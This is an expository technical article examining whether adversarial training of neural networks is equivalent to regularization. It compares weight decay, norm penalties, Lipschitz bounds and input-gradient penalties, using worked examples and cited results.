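# Is adversarial training of deep networks just regularization?

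## Adversarial training, and what "regularization" can mean

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, withstand inputs altered to fool them. For each training example, an algorithm searches small alterations for the one on which the current model does worst, and the model then learns from that altered version. Regularization, an older and vaguer idea, covers techniques that keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, so that it does better on new data. The standard example is weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights (the model's adjustable numbers) to the training objective.

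For linear models, adversarial training is nearly the same as regularization, because training against worst-case inputs amounts to penalizing the size of the weights. Researchers have made similar claims for deep networks, which stack many layers of simple nonlinear units. If those claims held in full, a penalty that takes little compute could replace the much slower search for worst-case inputs. Whether they hold depends on what "regularization" means and how closely the two methods must match.

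### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). These are inputs that a network gets wrong even though they are barely distinguishable from inputs it classifies correctly. The researchers used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and they succeeded on every network and image they tried. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, one small network misclassified every image after changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, but made no errors when random noise of 0.1 per pixel was added instead.

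In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that adversarial examples work because many small effects add up. If every pixel changes slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, the total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes much. Random noise changes some pixels in the harmful direction and others in the harmless one, so the effects mostly cancel. This explanation led them to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs little computation. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the model's error, and then changes every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction.

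The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the adversary may make, measured by a chosen norm. It limits the change to each pixel under the ℓ∞ norm and the Euclidean length of the whole change under the ℓ2 norm.

### The min-max objective and how PGD approximates it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that most later work uses:

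$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, x is an input, y is its correct label, δ is the adversary's change, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The quantity being minimized is the adversarial risk. Without the inner maximum, it would be the standard risk, the expected loss on unaltered inputs. In practice, an average over the training examples replaces the expectation.

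No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, so the usual approach is to climb towards it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)$$

Each round takes a small FGSM step of size α, and the projection Π then reduces any pixel change that exceeds the budget to the maximum allowed. After a fixed number of rounds, the training algorithm treats the final point as an ordinary example and updates the weights on it. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions when the maximizer is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, and Mądry and colleagues instead support the method by observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily in their runs.

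For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and seven PGD steps of size 2. Each weight update therefore needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. This extra computation is a large part of why people would like to get the same effect from a penalty.

To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, though they concede that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist. PGD gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum. The term "adversarial training" therefore covers both the exact objective, which theorems are about, and the PGD procedure, which experiments run. A proof about the exact objective does not necessarily apply to the procedure.

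### The dual norm

Another calculation that recurs throughout the subject is how much an adversary can change the output of a linear function. Suppose the function has two inputs with weights w = (3, −4), and the adversary has a budget of 0.1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each input may move by 0.1. The adversary does the most harm by raising the first input and lowering the second, which changes the output by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, or 0.1 times 7. Under the ℓ2 norm, the adversary does the most harm by moving the inputs in the direction of w, with δ = (0.06, −0.08), which changes the output by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, or 0.1 times 5.

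The multiplier, 7 in one case and 5 in the other, is the dual norm of w:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

For an ℓ∞ adversary the dual norm is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute weights. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The choice of norm matters more as inputs have more dimensions. With n weights of average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ adversary can shift the output by εmn, and n is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

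### Published definitions of regularization

Researchers began describing adversarial training as regularization early on because it reduced errors on unaltered test images, a benefit that had little to do with security. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network that made 1.6% errors on test digits with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout (a technique that switches off random units during training). Mixing adversarial examples into the training set reduced the error to below 1.2%, but only when they generated adversarial versions of each layer's outputs as well as of the images. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained another digit network on an equal mix of ordinary loss and FGSM loss, which they called an effective regularizer. It cut the test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, with dropout used in both cases.

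That usage fits the textbook definition. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in the chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning* of their book *Deep Learning*, define regularization as any modification to a learning algorithm that aims to reduce its generalization error but not its training error. They include adversarial training because it can lower error on the original test set. But it often raises that error instead. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered test images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. So if "generalization error" means error on unaltered inputs, adversarial training regularizes in one experiment and not in another. The definition depends on aim rather than outcome, but lowering that error was not the main aim. In lecture slides for the same chapter, Goodfellow (2016) describes adversarial training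 as mainly a security measure that can sometimes provide generic regularization.

Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a taxonomy of methods, object to the textbook's wording on different grounds. Weight decay lowered the training error of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and nobody wants a definition that excludes weight decay. Their own is broader still: any supplementary technique that aims at better results on the test set. What makes their paper useful here is the sorting that follows. They write the training objective as an average of

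$$E\big(f_w(x),t\big) + R(\ldots)$$

where E, the error function, compares the output with the target t, and R, the regularization term, may depend on anything except the target. A practical test separates them: one can compute R for an unlabelled example, and one cannot compute E. Regularization can then act in five places, namely the data, the architecture, E, R and the optimization procedure.

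Adversarial training fits more than one of these categories. Kukačka and colleagues classify it under data, as a transformation of the inputs whose parameters are chosen to maximize the network's error. They also list a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and note that adversarial training is equivalent to it. By their own rule that penalty belongs to E, because the loss depends on the target, but they list it with the regularization terms for convenience. Where adversarial training belongs therefore depends on which description of it is used.

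Hernández-García and König (2018) use a narrower definition in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*. They reserve "explicit regularization" for techniques designed specifically and solely to constrain a model's effective capacity, roughly the range of functions it can fit. They call any other reduction in overfitting implicit, whether it comes from the architecture, the data or the learning algorithm. Data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training images, such as shifted or flipped ones, is therefore implicit. They mention adversarial training as another technique that researchers study for its regularizing effect, though it has a different purpose.

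Their experiments give the distinction some substance. Across three image-classification architectures, augmentation alone raised accuracy by 8.57% on average relative to a bare baseline, while weight decay and dropout without augmentation raised it by 3.02%. They also measured the overall size of the weights. In a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or dropout, heavy augmentation lifted accuracy from 89.56% to 95.47% as the norm of the weights rose from 139.0 to 170.4. A method can improve generalization, then, while the weights grow. (That augmentation leaves effective capacity untouched is something they argue for and do not measure; the weight norm is, as they admit, a rough proxy.)

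### Four senses of the word

These definitions differ on what counts as regularization, but together they identify four things people mean when they call adversarial training regularization.

A *parameter penalty* is a term added to the training loss that depends only on the weights. The standard example is weight decay, whose term (λ/2)‖w‖² can be computed from the weights without the training data.

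A *data-dependent penalty* is a term added to the loss that depends on how the network's function behaves at or near the training inputs. An example from the taxonomy is the squared size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, which is large where small input changes move the output a lot. If two networks with different weights compute the same function, a Jacobian penalty has the same value for both, while a weight decay penalty generally differs between them.

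*Control of capacity* concerns the whole set of functions that a model class or training procedure can fit. One common measure is Rademacher complexity, which is estimated by labeling each training input +1 or −1 by coin flip, finding the function in the class that agrees best with those labels, and averaging that agreement over many sets of flips. Richer classes can fit random labels more closely. Adversarial training is regularization in this sense if it reduces such a measure, but the claim that it does is in tension with the finding that networks need more capacity to train well against strong attacks.

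Finally, regularization can mean a *change to the loss or data distribution*, where the model trains on different examples or with a different loss than it otherwise would. Adversarial training is regularization in this sense by construction. It is an unusual case, though, because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, ordinary augmentation uses transformations that are expected in the test set, while adversarial inputs are unlikely to occur naturally.

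The senses overlap. Kukačka and colleagues note, for instance, that adding a little Gaussian noise to the inputs (a change of data) approximates a Jacobian penalty (a data-dependent term). But evidence for one sense is not necessarily evidence for another, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

### Why "standard loss plus something" is too easy

There is a quick argument that adversarial training is always regularization, for any model whatever. For each example, write

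$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta) \;=\; \ell(x) \;+\; \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\Big]$$

with the network and label left out to save space. The bracket is never negative, since the adversary may choose to do nothing. So the adversarial loss is the standard loss plus a non-negative extra term, and an extra term is what a regularizer looks like.

The identity is true but uninformative, because any loss A equals any other loss B plus the difference A − B. By the same arithmetic, training on deliberately scrambled labels is ordinary training plus a "penalty". In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) use the decomposition more productively by putting a weight λ on the bracketed difference. This gives a family of objectives that trade standard risk against the excess risk the adversary causes. They observe that λ = 1 returns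 the usual adversarial objective, so the weight adds something only when λ differs from 1.

An equivalence becomes informative when the difference has a simpler form than the thing it came from, or properties that somebody already understands. Random noise supplies a clean example. Take a linear function w·x with squared error, and add to every coordinate of x independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The expected loss is

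$$(w\cdot x-y)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$$

The difference between noisy and ordinary training is σ²‖w‖², which depends on neither the example nor its label. This is weight decay, so everything known about weight decay applies. For adversarial training of a deep network, the corresponding difference depends on the weights, the input and the label together, and computing it requires solving the inner maximization. Calling it a "penalty" is useful only if it can be simplified.

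### Four strengths of claim

Even with a simple candidate penalty Ω in hand, "adversarial training is equivalent to penalizing Ω" can mean several things. From strongest to weakest:

1. *The same objective for every parameter setting.* The adversarial loss equals the standard loss plus λΩ whatever the weights are. The two methods then have the same gradients and the same minima, and one can swap them freely.
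2. *The same solutions for some penalty weight.* For a given budget ε there is some λ at which both objectives have the same minimizers. The right λ may depend on the data, in which case nobody knows it in advance. And away from the minimizers the objectives can differ, which matters for deep networks because training may never reach a minimizer.
3. *Agreement for small ε.* The difference between the two objectives shrinks faster than ε itself as the budget goes to zero. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville make a claim of roughly this kind when they call adversarial training the non-infinitesimal version of double backpropagation, a 1992 method that penalizes large derivatives with respect to the input. How small is small enough is a separate matter. Mądry and colleagues found that harmful perturbations lined up less and less with the gradient as the budget grew.
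4. *Similar measured robustness.* Two training methods yield networks with about the same accuracy under a stated attack and budget. This is a fact about an experiment, and it can change with the attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD, so two networks that tie against the weaker attack might be far apart against the stronger one.

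If adversarial training and a regularized method have the same objective at every budget, the other three claims follow. Those three are ordered more loosely, by how much a reader can safely conclude from each, and sharing solutions at one budget does not imply agreement at small ε.

Many published results are none of these, because they show only that the adversarial loss is *at most* the standard loss plus some penalty. Suggala and colleagues prove such an upper bound for the logistic loss, where the penalty is ε times the average, over examples, of the largest dual norm of the gradient of f within the budget. They acknowledge that a companion result is also only an upper bound, but still conclude from it that adversarial risk biases training towards smooth classifiers with small gradients. This may well be true, but the inequality does not prove it.

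Suppose network A has standard loss 0.2, adversarial loss 0.5 and penalty 4.0, while network B has standard loss 0.4, adversarial loss 0.7 and penalty 0.5. Both satisfy the bound, since each network's adversarial loss is below the sum of its standard loss and penalty (4.2 for A and 0.9 for B). Yet A is better under adversarial training, and B is better under the penalized objective. The bound guarantees that a low penalized objective means a low adversarial loss, which is a good reason to use the penalty as a defense. But it gives no reason to think that adversarial training lowers the penalty. Showing that would require a matching lower bound. Suggala and colleagues supply one only for linear classifiers, and the coefficient on its penalty is proportional to the classifier's error rate, so it is zero for a classifier that makes no mistakes. Also, the penalty in their bound for general networks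 still contains a maximization over the same set of perturbations that the adversary searches.

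## Why a penalty on weights works for linear models and fails for networks

For a linear model, a formula for the inner maximum shows exactly what adversarial training penalizes. The effect is close to a norm penalty on the weights, but the two differ even for linear models, and they differ much more for nonlinear ones.

### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

Take a classifier that computes w·x + b and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign. Its *margin* on an example is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct and grows as the prediction becomes more confident. The usual classification losses depend only on the margin and never rise as it grows, so the adversary does the most harm by making the margin as small as possible. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). By the definition of the dual norm, the largest drop within the budget is ε‖w‖\*, and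 therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(y(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)\big)=\ell\big(y(w\cdot x+b)-\epsilon\|w\|_*\big)$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a version that also covers regression. For any continuous convex loss, the worst case occurs when the output moves either up or down by exactly ε‖w‖\*.

With the earlier weights (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1, an example's margin falls from 2 to 1.3 under the ℓ∞ norm or to 1.5 under the ℓ2 norm.

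Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula for logistic regression under the ℓ∞ norm and compared it with an ordinary ℓ1 penalty. Both contain ε‖w‖₁, but adversarial training subtracts it from the margin inside the loss, while the ordinary penalty adds it to the loss. The table shows how much this difference affects the logistic loss when the margin falls by 0.7.

| Margin before the attack | Standard loss | Adversarial loss | Difference |
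|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.018 | 4.709 | 0.691 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.103 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.241 | 0.114 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

An ordinary ℓ1 penalty with coefficient 0.1 would add 0.7 to the loss in every row. Adversarial training adds nearly that much when the model gets an example badly wrong, and almost nothing when the model is confidently right.

Adversarial training can even push the weights in the opposite direction from weight decay. Doubling w doubles the margin from 2 to 4 and the adversary's effect from 0.7 to 1.4, so the margin after the attack rises from 1.3 to 2.6. If every training example keeps a positive margin under attack, scaling up the weights brings the adversarial loss arbitrarily close to zero, so adversarial training encourages the growth that weight decay stops. Adversarial training instead controls the ratio of each margin to ‖w‖\*, which is the distance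 from the example to the decision boundary.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) describes the same difference geometrically. If d is an example's signed distance from the boundary, positive on the correct side, the margin is ‖w‖d. An ℓ2 adversary reduces it to ‖w‖(d − ε). Adversarial training thus shifts the data towards the boundary by ε, while weight decay changes ‖w‖, the factor that scales distance in the loss.

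### When the equivalence is exact

There are linear settings in which the norm does come out of the loss. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty on the norm of its weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the penalty is equivalent to an adversary:

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i \text{hinge}(x_i+\delta_i)\;=\;\sum_i \text{hinge}(x_i)+c\,\|w\|_*$$

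This holds for every w and b, so it is an equivalence of the strongest kind. But it has two conditions. The adversary has a single budget c to divide among all the training examples, and the data must be non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every example right. (Suggala and colleagues, in a passing mention, give the condition the wrong way round.)

The proof shows why both conditions matter. The hinge loss rises by at most one unit for each unit of margin lost, so a total disturbance of c adds at most c‖w‖\* to the loss. To add exactly that much, the adversary needs one example on the sloping part of the loss, to which it applies the whole disturbance. Non-separable data always contain such an example, because any linear classifier gets at least one wrong. When the data are separable, a classifier may have every margin far above 1, and a small disturbance then adds nothing.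 The penalty is then only an upper bound, as Xu and colleagues point out for Gaussian kernels, which map inputs to features that always make the data separable. The same applies to deep networks that fit their training sets perfectly.

Adversarial training also violates the condition on the budget, because it gives each example its own budget. The adversary can then disturb all the examples at once, and the total damage depends on how many have margins small enough for the disturbance to matter. That number changes with w, so the norm has no fixed coefficient.

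*Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) gives the corresponding conditions for linear regression. When each example has its own budget of ε, adversarial training equals a norm penalty for all weights and data only if the loss is the sum of the absolute errors or the largest absolute error. The sum works because the adversary increases the absolute error on each example from |r| to |r| + ε‖w‖\*, where r is the model's original error, and the added amount is the same for every example.

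Squared error behaves differently, because

$$\big(|r|+\epsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2=r^2+2\epsilon|r|\,\|w\|_*+\epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

and the middle term multiplies the norm by the error. With ε‖w‖\* = 0.7, the adversary adds 0.49 to the loss of an example that the model fits perfectly and 3.29 to the loss of one with an error of 2.

When the loss is the square root of the summed squared errors and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget, Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the adversary adds between ε‖w‖₁ and √m · ε‖w‖₁ to the loss, where m is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the upper bound is 100 times the lower. They also show that, even for linear models, when the two objectives are not equivalent there may be no penalty strength at which the weights found by adversarial training minimize the penalized objective.

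### Linear regression and the adaptive penalty

In practice, adversarial training and a weight penalty often still give linear models similar solutions. Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarially trained regression with ridge regression and the Lasso. Ridge regression penalizes the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights, while the Lasso penalizes their ℓ1 norm and sets many of them to exactly zero. Using records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, they traced how the weights changed as the budget or the penalty strength varied. The curves for ℓ∞ adversarial training and the Lasso were almost indistinguishable. They also proved that these two methods share solutions, for some penalty strength, when the outputs are positive, the inputs are centered on zero and the fitted weights are small enough. No formula converts the budget into that penalty strength.

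Adversarial training and ridge regression behave differently when the model has more parameters than data points and can fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest dual norm for every perturbation budget up to a threshold. Ridge regression reaches the smallest exact fit only in the limit as its penalty weight goes to zero.

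A single data point shows how adversarial training differs from ridge regression. Let the input have length 1 and the target be 1, and let the model's output on that input be a. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget ε minimizes (|1 − a| + εa)². For any ε below 1, raising a toward 1 lowers this loss, so budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all give a = 1. Just above ε = 1, the best value drops to 0. Ridge regression minimizes (1 − a)² + λa², which gives a = 1/(1 + λ), so the fit shrinks smoothly as λ grows, to 0.91 at λ = 0.1 and 0.67 at λ = 0.5.

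Averaged over the data, the middle term in the expansion of the squared error is a norm penalty with a coefficient of 2ε times the model's average absolute error. The penalty is therefore heavy while the model fits badly and lighter once it fits well. As a result, Ribeiro and colleagues find that a good ℓ∞ budget does not depend on how noisy the outputs are, unlike a good penalty coefficient for the Lasso.

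Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, made this idea precise for the whole course of training. The setting is least-squares regression under an ℓ2 adversary, with very many input dimensions, inputs from one Gaussian distribution centered on zero, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that sees a fresh example at each step. In that setting, the average direction of the updates is the same as in ridge regression with a learning rate and a penalty weight that change as training goes on. The penalty weight is

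$$\lambda(q)=\frac{\epsilon^2+0.80\,\epsilon/q}{1+0.80\,\epsilon q}$$

where q is the norm of the weights divided by the model's root-mean-square error, and 0.80 stands for √(2/π). With a budget of 0.1, the penalty weight is 0.80 at q = 0.1, falls to 0.083 at q = 1 and reaches 0.010 at q = 10. So one fixed budget corresponds to penalties that differ by a factor of 80, depending on how well the model currently fits.

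The match is not exact, because the random part of the updates differs slightly between the two methods, by an amount that shrinks with the square of the budget. If q converges during training, the weights converge to the solution of an ordinary ridge regression with the final penalty weight. Finding that penalty weight in advance requires solving an equation that involves the data distribution and the learning rate. This equivalence between adversarial training and weight decay is the most detailed of those described here, but it covers only a linear model.

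### Weight decay and adversarial training on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to replace adversarial training with a weight penalty in a network. They used maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, on the MNIST digits. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer's weights with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of ε, was too strong and left the network stuck with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit.

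"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that weight decay overestimates what an adversary can do. A digit classifier has ten outputs, and a penalty on all the weights treats each output as if the adversary could attack it separately. But the adversary has to choose one perturbation, which cannot align with every output's weights at once. Hidden layers make the overestimate worse. The argument is sound, but the experiment behind it is weak. Galloway and colleagues object that the paper reports one number from one trial and doesn't specify the architecture or whether adversarial training was used at the same time.

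Galloway and colleagues argue the opposite, that weight decay is the better tool. Goodfellow and colleagues had tested an undefended logistic regression model that tells 3s from 7s. Galloway and colleagues returned to this task and measured errors against FGSM with ε = 0.25.

| Training method | Error on clean images | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1.6% | 99% |
| ℓ2 weight decay of 0.05, starting from the difference of the average digits | 4% | 59% |
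| ℓ2 weight decay of 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| ℓ1 weight decay of 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | 29% |

Weight decay clearly helps, and nobody seems to have tried it properly on this task before. But adversarial training does better at the same clean error, and since FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear model under the ℓ∞ norm, a stronger attack with the same budget cannot overturn that result. (An extreme ℓ1 penalty of 32 brought the FGSM error down to 25%. Galloway and colleagues offer this as a warning against trusting a single score.)

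They base their case for weight decay on other kinds of attack. When they turned a few well-chosen pixels fully on, the adversarially trained model's accuracy fell to chance, while the model with ℓ2 weight decay stayed reasonably accurate. They also found that adversarial training failed at ε = 0.5, where the perturbation is large enough to make the two digits overlap. They dispute that the adversarial penalty fades by itself. With ε = 0.25, they saw the weights shrink steadily while the training loss rose, because few examples reached the large margins at which the penalty disappears.

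These are good reasons to test a defense against more than one attack, but they are not evidence that the two methods are interchangeable. The pixel attack changes individual pixels by far more than 0.25, so it falls outside the budget that the adversarially trained model was meant to withstand. And if weight decay resists an attack that defeats adversarial training but does worse against another, the two have produced different classifiers. Galloway and colleagues conclude that the two methods can complement each other when perturbations are small.

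Later experiments with deep networks also suggest that weight decay and adversarial training are not substitutes. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compares several strengths of weight decay during adversarial training of a large image classifier. A weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ gave better robustness than 1×10⁻⁴ or 2×10⁻⁴ at the same clean accuracy. People who train robust networks therefore use both methods and have to tune the weight decay with some care.

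### A two-unit counterexample

A very small network shows why the linear argument does not carry over. Suppose there are two training examples, x = −1 with label −1 and x = +1 with label +1. The loss is the hinge loss and the budget is ε = 0.7. Compare two functions:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = clip(5x, −1, 1), which equals 5x near zero and stays flat at −1 or +1 once x is more than 0.2 from zero.

f and g both output −1 and +1 on the two examples, so both have a standard loss of zero. The adversary can move x = 1 down to 0.3, where f outputs 0.3, for a loss of 0.7, while g still outputs 1, for a loss of 0. By symmetry, the losses on the other example are the same, so the adversarial loss is 0.7 for f and 0 for g.

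Weight decay ranks them the other way. Each function can be built from two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

$$g(x)=\text{ReLU}(5x+1)-\text{ReLU}(5x-1)-1$$

For f, the incoming and outgoing weights all have size 1, so the sum of their squares is 4. For g, each unit needs an incoming and an outgoing weight whose product has size 5. The sum of squares is smallest when both weights have size √5, which gives a total of 20. (Weight decay usually excludes biases, the added constants.) The weight-decay penalty for g is thus five times that for f. Because the two have the same standard loss, any positive amount of weight decay favors f.

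A steeper straight line can also reach zero adversarial hinge loss. For example, 5x outputs 1.5 at x = 0.3. This is the effect described earlier, where larger weights help a linear model whose margins are already positive. Lines do worse than the clipped network under the absolute error |y − f(x)|, which penalizes overshooting and makes adversarial training of a linear model exactly a norm penalty. With this loss, a line of slope a through the origin has an adversarial loss of |1 − a| + 0.7|a|, which is never below 0.7, and adding a constant does not help, while the clipped network still has an adversarial loss of zero.

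A deep network can stay constant around each training example and change quickly between examples, which a linear model cannot do. Goodfellow and colleagues used this point in 2014 to argue that deep networks are in principle better placed than linear models to resist adversarial examples. To give two classes different outputs, a network's output must change steeply somewhere between them. Adversarial training allows this steepness wherever the adversary cannot reach, while weight decay penalizes it everywhere.

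### Why the product of layer norms is only an upper bound

The sum of squared weights has another defect as a measure of sensitivity. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the sum but not the function the network computes. A natural fix is to multiply the layers' weight norms instead of adding their squares.

The relevant size of a layer is its spectral norm, the operator norm for Euclidean length, which is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points. So if the first layer stretches a change in the input by at most ‖W₁‖, the second by at most ‖W₂‖ and so on, the whole network stretches it by at most the product:

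$$\text{Lip}(f)\;\le\;\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_L\|$$

Lip(f) is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the bound is exact for a single linear layer, which is the linear case. The bound is usually not exact for networks with more layers.

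One reason is that consecutive layers may stretch different directions the most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. The product of their norms is 100, but together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so their combined norm is 1.

The product of layer norms can also overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant because it doesn't account for which on-off patterns of the units can occur. A ReLU network is linear within each region where the pattern is fixed, and *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) shows that its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of the resulting matrix over all the regions. In the clipped network, each layer has norm √10, so the product gives a bound of 10. The slope could reach 10 only if both units pushed the output in the same direction, but their outgoing weights have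 opposite signs. The slope is 5 when one unit is on and 0 when both are on, because their effects cancel, so the true Lipschitz constant is 5.

*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) describes the bound as often quite loose. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the looseness to not using the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. People still use the bound because it takes little computation. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) notes that calculating the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no known method is efficient in general.

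An upper bound can still support a defense. If the product is small and the correct class leads the others by a wide enough gap, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction, and certifying this doesn't require running an attack. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) trains networks this way for ℓ2 perturbations, but reports that the corresponding bound for ℓ∞ is loose. However, a network can be robust without having small norms, and in experiments, penalties on the layers' spectral norms have given less protection than adversarial training.

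Even the exact Lipschitz constant would be the wrong quantity to penalize, for two reasons. First, Galloway and colleagues observe that multiplying a network's outputs by a constant changes its Lipschitz constant but neither its predictions nor the perturbations that fool it. Second, the Lipschitz constant measures the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, whether or not there are data nearby. The clipped network has a Lipschitz constant of 5 and a slope of 0 at both training examples. If those examples move to x = −0.1 and x = +0.1 while the weights stay the same, the slope at each becomes 5. With the same budget of 0.7, the adversary now adds 1.5 to the hinge loss, where it previously added nothing. Any penalty that depends only on the weights has the same value in both cases, so it can't track the network's adversarial loss, which also depends on where the data are.

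## Input-gradient penalties as an approximation for small perturbations

To approximate the adversarial loss, a penalty must depend on how the network behaves around each training example. The simplest such penalty is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input at that example. When the perturbation budget is small enough, the loss plus a multiple of this penalty approximates the adversarial loss. How small the budget must be depends on the network.

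### The first-order expansion

When the input changes by a small δ, a differentiable loss changes almost linearly:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+\nabla_x\ell(x)\cdot\delta$$

The vector ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which FGSM also uses. On the right-hand side, δ appears only in a linear function whose weights are the entries of the gradient. The adversary's largest gain is therefore the budget times the dual norm of those weights, as for any linear function:

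$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_*$$

The added term is an *input-gradient penalty*. For an ℓ∞ adversary, it is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and the FGSM perturbation attains it. For an ℓ2 adversary, it is ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient. Both penalties depend on the data.

The penalty also shrinks on examples that the model classifies correctly with high confidence, as the true adversarial term does. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the penalty is ε‖w‖\* multiplied by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. That factor is 0.98 at a margin of −4 and 0.12 at a margin of 2. If ε‖w‖\*, the most that the adversary can lower the margin, is 0.7, the penalty at a margin of −4 is 0.687 and the true increase in loss is 0.691. At a margin of 2, the penalty is 0.083 and the true increase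 is 0.114.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the penalty for an ℓ∞ adversary, the sum of the absolute slopes, grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The proof covers ReLU networks with standard random starting weights, almost regardless of architecture. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in direct proportion to the number of inputs, but standard initialization makes each weight smaller when a unit has more inputs. Going from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels multiplies the inputs by 49 and the penalty by about 7. The growth persisted after training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, though strong adversarial training removed it.

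The choice of norm seems to matter less than one might expect. In the networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were nearly proportional, so a penalty that shrank one also shrank the other. Gradient components that behave like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size would produce this pattern.

### Mixing clean and perturbed examples

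Many versions of adversarial training average the loss on the clean example with the loss on the perturbed one. Proposition 3 of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues covers this case. Up to first order in ε,

$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(x)+\ell(x+\delta^\star)\big]\approx\ell(x)+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_*$$

where δ\* is the worst perturbation within the budget. The factor of one half appears because only half of the objective contains the attack. It matters when people compare penalty coefficients with budgets. A coefficient of 4/255 corresponds to a budget of 8/255 in the even mixture, but to a budget of 4/255 if the model trains on perturbed examples alone.

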